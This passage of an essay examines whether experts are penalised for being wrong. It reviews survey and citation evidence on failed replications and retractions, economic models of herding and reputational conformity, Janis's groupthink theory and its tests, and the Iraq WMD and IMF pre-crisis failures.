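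These models give good reason to doubt that ambition must make scientists conform. They are less useful for judging whether scientists suffer for being wrong, because Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so nobody in his example wins the prize with a wrong structure. When he extended the model to rival theories, he assumed that a theory which overcomes all its difficulties is true, an assumption he called "very optimistic". Without such assumptions, the prize goes to whoever first persuades the other chemists. A prize for being first also rewards haste, since a chemist who spends another year checking may lose to one who doesn't.

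### What people say about scientists who were wrong

To test whether scientists lose standing when they are wrong, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults about a Researcher X who had published an interesting result. The respondents rated X's ability and ethics, and how likely the result was to be true. They then gave new ratings for each of several things that might have happened next.

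When another researcher replicated the result, X's rating for ability rose by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). It rose by almost as much, 0.26, when X repeated the study, got a different answer and published it. In that case X's rating for ethics rose by 0.44, compared with 0.28 after a successful replication, although respondents now thought the original result less likely to be true. X did worst by never following up the result, which lowered the ability rating by 0.50.

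X fared worse when someone else failed to replicate the result. X's ratings fell slightly or moderately, and fell further if X criticised the replication. They rose if X conceded that the result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the two disagreed. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* takes survey evidence of this kind as a sign that researchers may have good reason to fear for their reputations. That seems fair, but X could more than recover the loss by responding well.

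Ebersole and his colleagues also questioned 428 students and 313 psychology researchers, who gave broadly similar answers. The researchers were more forgiving towards an X who never followed up. Both the public and the researchers thought a scientist with "boring but certain" results was better and more ethical than one with "exciting but uncertain" results. The public also expected the boring scientist to get the job, whereas the researchers, who know how hiring works, expected the exciting one to get it and keep it.

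Scientists may also overestimate how much a failed replication would damage their own reputations. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had blogged about it. Some imagined the finding was their own and predicted how other scientists would react, while the rest imagined it was someone else's and said how they themselves would react. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, the average was 2.87 for one's own finding and 2.24 for another person's. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm. But people often describe themselves as kinder than they expect others to be, so the lower figure could instead be an underestimate.

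Some of these imaginary scientists then posted online that they seemed to have been wrong, while others stood by the finding. Participants judging someone else thought admitting the error did less harm than standing by the finding (2.09 against 2.38). Those imagining themselves in that position expected the admission to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90).

In five experiments published in 2025, a total of 2,420 Americans read an invented news story about a professor of psychology or medicine whose finding had failed to replicate. They trusted professors who admitted they were wrong more than those who refused to. An admission did not directly raise trust in science as a whole. In one experiment it slightly reduced support for funding science, compared with a story in which nobody had asked the professor for comment.

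In all of these studies, people judged imaginary scientists they knew very little about, and nobody chose between two job candidates. Real researchers seem to find admitting error risky, or at least not worth the trouble. APS Observer's *On the Right Side of Being Wrong* describes a survey in which 44% of 316 researchers said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Only 17% of those researchers said their doubts were on public record. Some of the others worried about how going public would look or about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and some thought it unnecessary because hardly anyone had noticed the paper. *Making Patient Data Count*, a commentary from June 2026, reports that many researchers still hesitate to share their data in case colleagues find errors and blame them.

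### Citations after a failed replication

Citations show what researchers do in practice, not how they answer hypothetical questions. Citations can be critical, but we would expect favourable ones to fall sharply if peers withdrew credit from findings that failed.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four cases in which the evidence against the original finding was about as strong as psychology provides. Teams of 17 to 36 laboratories had repeated the studies with samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals. One case concerned "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use. Its best-known study, from 1998, had 67 participants, while the replication had 2,141 and found an effect close to zero. Before the replication, 79% of citations to the 1998 paper were favourable, and afterwards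 77% were. In 2019, only 18% of papers citing the 1998 paper also cited the replication.

The response was a little stronger for the claim that people find cartoons funnier when holding a pen between their teeth makes them smile. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. Across the four cases, only about half of the papers that cited both the original study and its replication, and still favoured the original, gave a reason for doing so. Researchers may have had good reasons. The ego-depletion replication, for instance, used a computer task that differed from the 1998 procedure.

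Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) reported in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* that papers that later failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that held up. Only 12% of the citations made after a failure acknowledged it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, said that papers which replicate are cited "153 times less", but the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper that the difference was 153 citations in total.

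Gelman also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that papers shouldn't be sorted into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one repeat study reached statistical significance. One of the blog's readers wondered whether replicators pick papers that are both famous and surprising, which would help to produce the pattern. The papers that failed already had more citations before anyone tried to replicate them. The comparison therefore suggests that surprising results attract attention, but it can't show whether a paper loses anything when it fails to replicate.

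Comparing papers with their own past is a better way to measure how failed replications affect citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated how many citations they would have received otherwise. The average fell from about 24 a year to 21, a decline of 14%, and the gap widened with time. The loss of favourable citations may be larger, because some of the later citations were critical. But psychologists were also becoming warier of small studies in those years, so the failed replications may not explain the whole decline. An earlier analysis of 95 replications, *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little sign that citations adjusted. It may have been too small, since Clark and her colleagues calculated that their own method needed about 100 failed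 replications to detect the initial drop reliably.

Economists seem to respond even less. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined critical comments that the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, published between 2010 and 2020. The comments had no effect on citations to the original papers, even when they identified substantial problems. Other economists barely cited the comments either. This fits poorly with Merton's account, in which rivals have something to gain by exposing an error. When Ankel-Peters and his colleagues surveyed the critics and the original authors, the two sides often disagreed about whether the original contribution survived the criticism, and such disagreement makes errors hard to punish.

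The evidence from systems biology, where researchers build mathematical models of living cells, is more encouraging. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* puts the citation advantage of reproducible models at about 30% for 2013 to 2020. Perhaps this is because researchers have to run a model to build on it, so they soon find out if it doesn't work, whereas a psychologist can cite ego depletion in an introduction without relying on it.

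Citations may also fail to reflect what colleagues say in private. According to *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, researchers were frustrated that certain studies remained highly cited even though the community knew informally that the findings could not be replicated. Some reputations may therefore have suffered among insiders without any trace in the journals. But Polanyi's system also needs people in neighbouring fields to hear about such problems, and they mostly have only the journals to rely on.

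### Retraction for fraud and for honest error

The penalty for error is clearer when a journal retracts, or formally withdraws, a paper. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier work of researchers who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by other people. Citations to the earlier work, which had not itself been retracted, fell by an average of 6.9% a year. There was no such loss when the researchers had reported the error themselves.

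*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) distinguished retractions for misconduct from retractions for honest mistakes. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones, but only when the cause was fraud or other misconduct. This suggests that peers draw conclusions about the scientist from a retraction for fraud. If they learn that a trusted scientist invented one set of data, they have reason to doubt all the others, whereas they learn much less about the rest of the work from an honest mistake.

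Some authors stop publishing after a retraction, so citations don't capture the whole penalty. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025), in *Characterizing the Effect of Retractions on Publishing Careers*, found that this was common, particularly among less experienced authors and after retractions that attracted wide attention. Those who continued publishing kept and formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction. The departures are hard to interpret, since universities dismiss some people for fraud and many young researchers leave science anyway.

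An honest retraction doesn't have to ruin a scientist. American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) reports that 22 Nobel laureates have retracted 41 papers between them. One of them, the chemist Frances Arnold, announced a retraction on Twitter in January 2020, explained that she had been busy and had not done her job well, and received a lot of praise. But she had already won her Nobel Prize in 2018, so the embarrassment was less of a risk to her than it would be to someone awaiting a tenure decision.

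Less famous researchers have had mixed experiences. *Opening the black box of article retractions* reports on a survey of authors who retracted papers because of mistakes in handling data. Some found their colleagues and journals supportive. Others had peers who told them that they were sabotaging themselves and that science would correct itself, and one respondent now teaches students never to admit an error. Part of the trouble is that journals use the same label, "retracted", for honest mistakes and fraud. *American Scientist* argues that retraction would carry less stigma if journals used it more often for honest mistakes, but many publishers and scientists still see it as a way to fight misconduct.

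### What the penalty attaches to

Peers punish misconduct when they find out about it. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel lost his university post in 2011 after he admitted inventing data. There is less evidence that peers punish researchers for refusing to correct an error. People in surveys disapprove of it, and authors who report their own errors seem to escape the loss of citations that follows other retractions. But researchers who quietly stop believing in a paper usually face no penalty for saying nothing, because nobody knows they have changed their minds.

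Researchers who are wrong but have not committed misconduct face comparatively mild consequences, and those consequences come late. A typical paper in Clark and colleagues' sample had been in print for about ten years when the failed replication appeared. By then it had probably already had whatever effect it would have on its author's chances of tenure.

Defenders of the system can reply that it should work this way. If X-rays reveal the structure of Kitcher's molecule, the four chemists who built models will have backed the wrong method. But if their university punished them for it, all 12 chemists would use X-rays next time. Ebersole and colleagues similarly write that scientists who are seldom wrong aren't pushing hard enough at the frontier. Nosek (2025), in *Science becomes trustworthy by constantly questioning itself*, attributes science's trustworthiness to self-criticism and self-correction,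 which are compatible with many individual errors. But someone still has to correct those errors, and the economists who wrote those critical comments got very little credit for it.

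## The case that penalties for error produce conformity

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes argued that long-term investors do the public the most good. But they also attract the most criticism wherever a committee, board or bank manages the money, because their choices look eccentric. If they succeed, people become surer that they are rash, and if they fail in the short run, which is very likely, they get little mercy. Worldly wisdom, Keynes wrote, teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

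If he was right, penalizing experts for their mistakes could backfire. An expert can avoid embarrassment by being right or by making only the errors that everyone else makes, and the second is often easier. Economists have modeled when people would choose the second. In some of these models, a group settles on a wrong answer even though nobody in it cares about reputation. Those models are worth understanding first because they show how much conformity there would be without any concern for reputation.

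### Copying by people who only want to be right

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Suppose they are doctors deciding whether to adopt a new treatment, and they gain only by being right. Before anyone looks into it, the treatment has an even chance of working. Each doctor has some private evidence (a "signal") that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not why.

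The first doctor follows their own signal. If the second doctor's signal agrees, the second makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel out and the chances are even again, so assume the second doctor follows their own signal. Now suppose the first two doctors both adopted the treatment and the third doctor's signal is unfavourable. It cancels one of the favourable signals, which leaves one favourable signal and a 70% chance that the treatment works. The third doctor should therefore adopt the treatment whichever signal they receive. The fourth doctor can work this out, and so learns nothing from the third's choice. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so the fourth adopts the treatment too, as does every later doctor.

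The first two doctors are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The rest of the time they disagree, and the next two start afresh. A cascade eventually begins, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. A doctor deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps. But if 21 doctors voted by secret ballot, each following a private signal, the majority would be wrong only 2.6% of the time, because the vote would use all 21 signals, while a cascade ignores every signal after the first matching pair.

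The error rate depends a good deal on what the second doctor does when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the 1992 paper, that doctor tosses a coin. The third doctor then can't tell whether the second one agreed because of evidence or the coin toss, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 24.7%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that overconfidence can therefore help other people, because a second doctor who overrates their own signal will always follow it, which gives everyone after them better information.

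If everyone knows that the first doctor is right 71% of the time, the second should defer to the first whatever the second signal is. So should all the others, and the whole profession is then wrong 29% of the time. The survey mentions an old precaution against this. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

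Brown (2026), in *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights*, gives the example of a transplant team whose patient is fifteenth in the queue for a kidney. The team knows that the doctors of the patients ahead declined it, but not why. Those patients may have been too ill for surgery or a poor match, but the team suspects that something is wrong with the kidney and declines it too. The 1992 paper has an example that academics may recognise: a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the manuscript.

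Experiments give the theory partial support. In field experiments cited in the survey, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices even when their own information pointed the other way. But volunteers in laboratory versions of the game break out of cascades much more often than the theory predicts. Cascades are fragile even in theory, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on, so one new piece of public evidence can be enough to end them.

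Suppose the hospital now fines every doctor who chooses wrongly. Their choices don't change, because each doctor was already making the choice most likely to be right. The fine wouldn't make them investigate more either. If getting a signal takes even a little effort, the second doctor will do without one. Copying the first doctor is right 70% of the time, and a second signal doesn't improve on that, because it either confirms the first or makes the two options equally likely.

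Fines can help when people misread each other's choices. If the second doctor mistakes the first one's choice one time in ten, copying is right only 66% of the time, and getting a signal is worthwhile if the fine is large enough. Without that incentive, the group can do worse than its members would alone. According to the survey, this is one possible explanation for the disasters that Janis attributed to groupthink.

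Traders have some protection against herding that doctors lack. As people buy a share its price rises, so the hundredth buyer gets a worse deal than the first. Scientists who join a consensus late face no similar disadvantage. But prices may not protect traders completely. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds persist even with observable prices when investors in the model no longer have to act in a fixed order.

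### Sharing the blame

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers have a reputation to protect. The model's main assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarizes it in *Reputational Herding*, is that able people observe "a piece of the same truth" and the others observe noise.

Suppose half of all advisers are able, and their evidence is right 90% of the time. The other half are poor, and their evidence is no better than a coin toss, so the average is again 70%. Two able advisers who study the same question see the same evidence, so they are either both right or both wrong (a sudden war, for example, would fool them both). Nobody knows who is able, including the advisers themselves. Before anyone sees evidence, a project is as likely to succeed as to fail. The first adviser honestly predicts whether it will succeed, and the second hears this prediction before making one. After everyone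 sees the outcome, an employer estimates how likely each adviser is to be able, and the advisers care only about that estimate.

If the employer assumes that both predictions were honest, the chance that the second adviser is able comes out as follows.

| Second adviser | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 66% | 33% |
| Disagreed with the first | 60% | 7% |

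If two advisers disagree, at least one must be a poor adviser. If the second adviser was wrong, the employer has a good idea which one it is. If both were wrong together, both may be able but unlucky.

Suppose the second adviser's evidence contradicts the first adviser's prediction, and the two are equally likely to be right. If the second adviser predicts honestly, the employer's confidence in the second adviser becomes 60% or 7% with equal chances, which averages 33%. If the second adviser copies the first, it becomes 66% or 33%, an average of about 50%, so the second adviser copies. An employer who understands this learns nothing from the second prediction and stays at the original 50%, which is still better for the adviser than 33%. An employer who doesn't understand it sees two advisers agree and thinks the prediction has an 82% chance of being right, when the chance is 70%.

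This is weaker than what Keynes said. In the table, a lone success (60%) is far better for a reputation than a shared failure (33%), and the risk of a lone failure deters the second adviser. Keynes's ordering, with shared failure better than lone success, holds if able advisers are common but often wrong, as they might be in forecasting exchange rates. If 90% of advisers are able and able ones are right only 55% of the time, the second adviser has a 94% chance of being able after a shared failure and a 52% chance after a lone success.

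The result depends on the advisers caring about their reputations and not about the project, on one hearing the other first, and on neither knowing who is able. Scharfstein and Stein thought it also depended on able people making the same mistakes. If able advisers erred independently, the employer would judge the second adviser only on that adviser's own prediction, putting the chance that the adviser is able at 64% if the prediction was right and 17% if it was wrong. Copying would bring no advantage, because either prediction would be equally likely to be right.

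In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that independent errors remove the reason to copy only if success and failure are exactly equally likely to begin with. Suppose 60% of similar projects succeed. The first adviser reports favourable evidence and the second has unfavourable evidence. The two cancel, so the chance of success is still 60%. The second adviser's expected standing is 45% after predicting success and 36% after reporting the unfavourable evidence, so the second adviser copies the first even though their errors are independent.

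Copying may be harmless here, since success is more likely than failure. But if the project would earn $1 million by succeeding and lose $2 million by failing, a 60% chance of success means it would lose $200,000 on average. The second adviser would still back it, because the employer counts correct predictions rather than profits.

Advisers who know they are good behave differently. In a version of the model where able advisers all see exactly the same thing and employers give everyone a 50% chance of being able, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that advisers will contradict a colleague only if they have private grounds to put their own chance above two-thirds. This creates another distortion, because some advisers with poor prospects also contradict their colleagues to look like the confident ones.

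### Shading and exaggerating

Many experts give a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the honest forecast, which allows for both, is 3%. An employer will judge the quality of the forecaster's evidence by how close it comes to the result. The forecaster expects a result of about 3%, and so wants the employer to think the evidence pointed to 3% too. The forecaster therefore reports a number below 3%, closer to the 2% everyone expected. The employer allows for this, which gives the forecaster a reason to lower the number further, and the employer can no longer believe precise forecasts.

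Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, reviews later work in which Ottaviani and Sørensen developed this argument. In their model, a forecaster can credibly send at most two distinct messages, "higher than expected" or "lower than expected", and can't credibly say by how much. Ranking forecasters against one another makes no difference if their evidence is independent. This counts against Koppl's hope that competition would keep experts honest, though he was thinking of rivals who re-examine the same evidence, a case the model doesn't cover.

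A prize for the most accurate forecast has the opposite effect. If inflation turns out close to 2%, many forecasters will share the prize, but a forecaster who correctly predicts 3.5% will share it with very few. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when a contest has many entrants, they all put more weight on their private evidence than they would in an honest forecast. A forecaster who believes inflation will be 3% might therefore say 2.5% to an employer and 3.5% in a contest.

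The distortion can also change over a career. In a model by Prendergast and Stole (1996), which Valsecchi describes, able people have better information and so have more reason to depart from what everyone expects. Newcomers therefore exaggerate their departures to look able. Later, changing their minds would suggest that their earlier judgements were poor, so they become too reluctant to respond to new evidence. Li (2007) found that changing one's mind can look good if able people's information improves faster than other people's, because an adviser who never revises anything then looks less able.

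Committees have a further reason to agree, at least in public. Visser and Swank (2007) modelled committees in which able members have perfect private information and the others have worthless information. Two able members could never disagree, so an open split would reveal to outsiders that at least one member lacks ability. Members therefore settle their differences in private and present a united front, and their concern for appearances can also distort the decision.

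### When a good name makes an expert cautious

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) sets out when famous experts hold back, even though a mistake might do them little harm. An adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the organisation tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it works, and the adviser's standing rises or falls. Safe advice produces no such visible result, so the adviser's standing doesn't change. A drug reviewer who asks for another trial is in much the same position as an adviser who recommends the safe option.

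If a visible success would add G to the adviser's standing and a visible failure would take away L, the adviser recommends the risky option only when its chance of success is above

L / (G + L).

In an invented example, a junior adviser who would gain 20 points from a success and lose 10 from a failure would want to be at least 33% sure of success (10/30). A famous adviser, whom everyone already thinks excellent, might gain only 5 points and lose 20, and so would want to be at least 80% sure (20/25). The required confidence rises with standing if the loss from a failure grows proportionally more than the gain from a success.

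If the junior adviser's loss from a failure doubles to 20 points, the formula's threshold rises from 33% to 50%, and the organisation never hears about ideas with a 40% chance of working, some of which would have been worth trying. If the gain and the loss both double, the threshold stays the same. A bonus for success lowers it. For the famous adviser, a bonus worth 15 points would cut the threshold from 80% to 50%. The chance that the organisation follows the advice doesn't affect the threshold, because it scales the gain and the loss equally. A stricter approval committee would therefore not change what advisers recommend, but the organisation would try fewer of the risky ideas and learn less about its advisers.

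A good reputation doesn't always make experts more cautious. If success is stronger evidence of ability for people at the top than for juniors, whose successes might be credited to their supervisors, famous advisers will be bolder than juniors. An unknown expert with a long career ahead may also take risks early to build a record, then become careful once there is a record to lose.

Lukyanov and Vlasova have no data on which case is more common. They predict that senior advisers recommend fewer risky options and succeed more often with those they recommend, but we would see the same pattern if senior advisers were better at choosing. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model with nearly the opposite result, in which money managers with good reputations pay for their own information and those with poor reputations copy others.

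### What fuller records would change

The penalties in these models come from observers who have little information. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the employer sees only one prediction from each adviser and one outcome. Supporters of accountability can reply that this is a reason to keep better records, and on several points the models support them.

Suppose the employer had 20 predictions from each adviser, on unrelated questions. An able adviser would get about 18 right and a poor one about 10. If an adviser got 18 right, the odds of that adviser being able would be more than 1,000 to 1, and it would hardly matter whom the adviser had agreed with. But the record of an adviser who always copied would reflect other people's ability, so the advisers would have to write down their predictions before hearing anyone else's.

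A group can also recover from a wrong start if people see each other's evidence as well as their conclusions. If each doctor in the cascade published their private signal along with their choice, contrary signals would eventually outweigh the wrong start. Stating a probability can also reveal the signal. If the first doctor has a favourable signal and says 70%, the second says 84% after another favourable signal and 50% after an unfavourable one, so everyone can tell which signal the second doctor received.

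The scale has to be fine enough, however. Suppose the doctors must choose between 0%, 50% and 100%, and each wants the best Brier score, which is the lowest. If the first doctor is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.6 from saying 100% and 0.5 from saying 50%, so the doctor says 50%. That answer gives the next doctor no information, so every later doctor says 50% too. Bikhchandani and his colleagues calculate that moving from three options to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

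Publishing more can also do harm. If an official forecast that is right 71% of the time is released before anyone else has spoken, everyone copies it and they never reveal their private evidence, just as when the slightly better doctor goes first. *The delegated portfolio management problem* raises a similar worry about making fund managers disclose their holdings more often, since that would make them easier to copy.

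Records of predictions are least useful for judging cautious advice. An adviser can record the probability that a rejected option would have worked, but usually nobody finds out whether it would have. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is an exception, because other countries had approved the drug and its effects were seen there. Records are also less useful when predictions are few. An official who advises on wars may make fewer than 20 in a career, and will have to answer to people who remember one or two of them.

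## Groupthink in government and international bodies

When an official judgement about a war or a financial crisis proves badly wrong, a government or parliament may set up an inquiry. Well-known inquiries into Iraqi weapons, the crash of 2008 and Britain's preparations for Covid all blamed groupthink. The term comes from a theory that is narrower than everyday use of the word suggests and that has done poorly in many tests.

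### Janis's theory and its tests

Janis based the theory on American foreign policy decisions. Four had gone badly: leaving Pearl Harbor unprepared, crossing into North Korea in 1950, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and escalating the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added President Nixon's Watergate cover-up.

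According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Janis thought that groupthink required a cohesive group that was also badly organised or under stress. A badly organised group might be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushed a favourite plan, lack methodical procedures, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and views. The stress might come from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma.

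Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on anyone who doesn't, and some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from bad news. The group then considers few options and makes no backup plan. Janis insisted that an observer should find practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the poor decision-making, before diagnosing it.

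Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews tests of groupthink theory based on historical cases. In one, Janis and two colleagues examined 19 international crises and found that the more flawed the process by which American presidents and their advisers reached a decision, the worse it turned out. This supports the theory's last link, between poor decision-making and bad outcomes, but most other theories of decision-making would predict the same. In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues compared ten decisions, using books and articles about them. Poor organisation seemed to lead to a drive for agreement, and then to the symptoms of groupthink and poor decision-making, but they found no support for the roles of cohesion and stress. The people who wrote those books knew how each decision had turned out, which may have affected how they described the meetings.

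The researcher McCauley counted how many of eight suggested conditions for groupthink were present in each of Janis's cases. He split the missile crisis in two because President Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed on tough military action, then carefully considered which action to take.

| Decision | Conditions present (of 8) | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Badly |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Badly |
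| Missile crisis, agreeing on a military response | 6 | Well |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Badly |
| North Korea | 5 | Badly |
| Missile crisis, choosing a blockade | 5 | Well |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | Well |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Badly |

The five failures had 5.4 conditions on average and the three successes had 5. Eight decisions are too few to settle much, but they give little reason to think the conditions distinguish bad decisions from good ones. McCauley argued that some conditions, such as insulation and a leader who pushes a plan, predict groupthink better than others. He also concluded that advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam went along in public without being convinced, whereas those in the other groupthink cases came to share the group's beliefs. Janis's examples therefore seem to include both preference falsification and sincere agreement.

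Laboratory tests have given the theory less support. In a 1984 experiment, *Groupthink*, highly cohesive groups without proper procedures tended to make the poorest decisions, as Janis would have expected. But in 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions by having people act out a decision. Aldag reports that two held, seven effects ran significantly the opposite way, and 14 predictions found no support. Other research found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people feel safer arguing with friends. Defenders can reply that volunteers acting out a scenario are under far less stress than a president's advisers in a crisis. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, adds that researchers have adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

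Aldag complains that supporters of groupthink theory keep altering it instead of giving it up. Some people now use "groupthink" for whatever a group did before a bad decision, and by that definition every bad group decision confirms the theory.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, about five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, nobody found the expected stockpiles or an active nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It blamed a "group think" dynamic, in which analysts presumed from the start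 that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

The committee's staff spent a year on the review, interviewed more than 200 people and read tens of thousands of pages. They found that analysts had assumed that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of weapons work at a suspected biological site, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. The estimate that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons depended largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving such weapons. That judgement was based largely on sightings of a particular tanker truck.

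Some agencies dissented, most of all over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. In April 2001 the Department of Energy judged that they were more likely for conventional weapons, and it later identified a particular rocket as the likely use. The State Department's intelligence bureau also saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

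These dissenters did not censor themselves, and the 2002 estimate recorded dissenting opinions. But that December the CIA's assessment of Iraq's weapons declaration, titled "U.S. Analysis", went to the president without the known objections of the State and Energy departments. A State Department analyst complained by email, and an Energy Department analyst replied that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the director of central intelligence had not known all the agencies' views on the tubes before September 2002. This looks more like the monopoly on advice that Koppl warned about than Janis's close-knit group, since one agency controlled much of the information that reached senior officials.

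The committee said it found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration, though CNN (2004) reported that committee members disagreed over whether anyone had pressured the analysts. The committee did think that earlier failures had affected the analysts. The agencies learned after the 1991 Gulf War that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and after the September 11 attacks critics said the agencies had failed to "connect the dots". Criticism for missing two threats may well have made the agencies more likely to raise a false alarm about the next one.

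Critics of the committee thought it expected too much. A writer for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, FPRI (2005), argued that it didn't understand how hard it is to judge from incomplete, ambiguous and possibly deceptive information. According to the publisher's summary on Hoopla of his book, the political scientist Robert Jervis thought that neither groupthink nor political pressure adequately explained the failure, because the analysts' inferences were plausible given what they knew. Iraq had, after all, lied about its earlier programmes. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, quotes him as calling the agencies' interpretation of Saddam Hussein "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". The reviewer thought the agencies' real failure was presenting it with such certainty.

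The committee partly agreed. Its staff tried to finish assessing the earlier evidence before considering what people had learned after the war, and it accepted that analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq *might* have kept some weapons. But earlier assessments had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons, whereas the 2002 estimate said that it did. Anyone with access to the sources could have made this criticism in 2002, without hindsight.

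### The IMF before the crash

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries of danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined why the IMF had failed to give such a warning. Between 2004 and 2007, most staff believed that large banks in rich countries were sound and that financial innovation was spreading risk safely. In April 2007, months before the crisis began, the IMF announced that risks to the world economy had declined.

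Some people at the IMF had disagreed, as some had at the intelligence agencies. Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist when he gave his warning in 2005. The IMF put the speech on its website, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that it had no effect on the organisation's work programme or main publications. In spring 2005, a member of the IMF's board had described the favourable outlook as "the calm before the storm". In 2006, most of the staff who reviewed a draft on financial stability doubted its claim that innovation had made banks more resilient. Staff experts also sketched how a crisis might spread through the financial system, but nobody followed this up. When the evaluators asked why Rajan had made so little difference, the most common answer was that colleagues thought his scenario improbable. Some people blamed rivalry over who should lead on financial questions.

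The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which used documents, interviews, focus groups and workshops, also found that staff had little reason to disagree. Several senior staff told the office that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff saw that nobody was penalised for a conforming assessment, even when it proved wrong.

In October 2009, one of the IMF's regional departments surveyed its own staff. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reports that just under half of the economists agreed that managers considered and listened to their ideas. Fewer than a third thought the department made itself heard when the IMF reviewed its policy papers and main publications. Almost half called incentives a serious obstacle to this, because people got little credit for good comments. One complained that there was "no courage to take on countries, especially G7" (seven large rich economies).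 But the survey covered only one department and took place after the crash, when people who had missed it had good reason to remember the organisation holding them back.

How IMF staff treated different countries may be better evidence. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, staff were more comfortable giving harsh messages to smaller and poorer countries than to the largest shareholders, some of which pressed them to soften criticism. The staff worked in the same organisation and had learned much the same economics, so the difference suggests that they were wary of powerful governments. Poorer countries also tended to have problems that economists already knew how to spot, which could explain part of the difference. That explanation fits Switzerland less well, since it is a rich country with large banks and IMF staff did raise concerns about its financial system.

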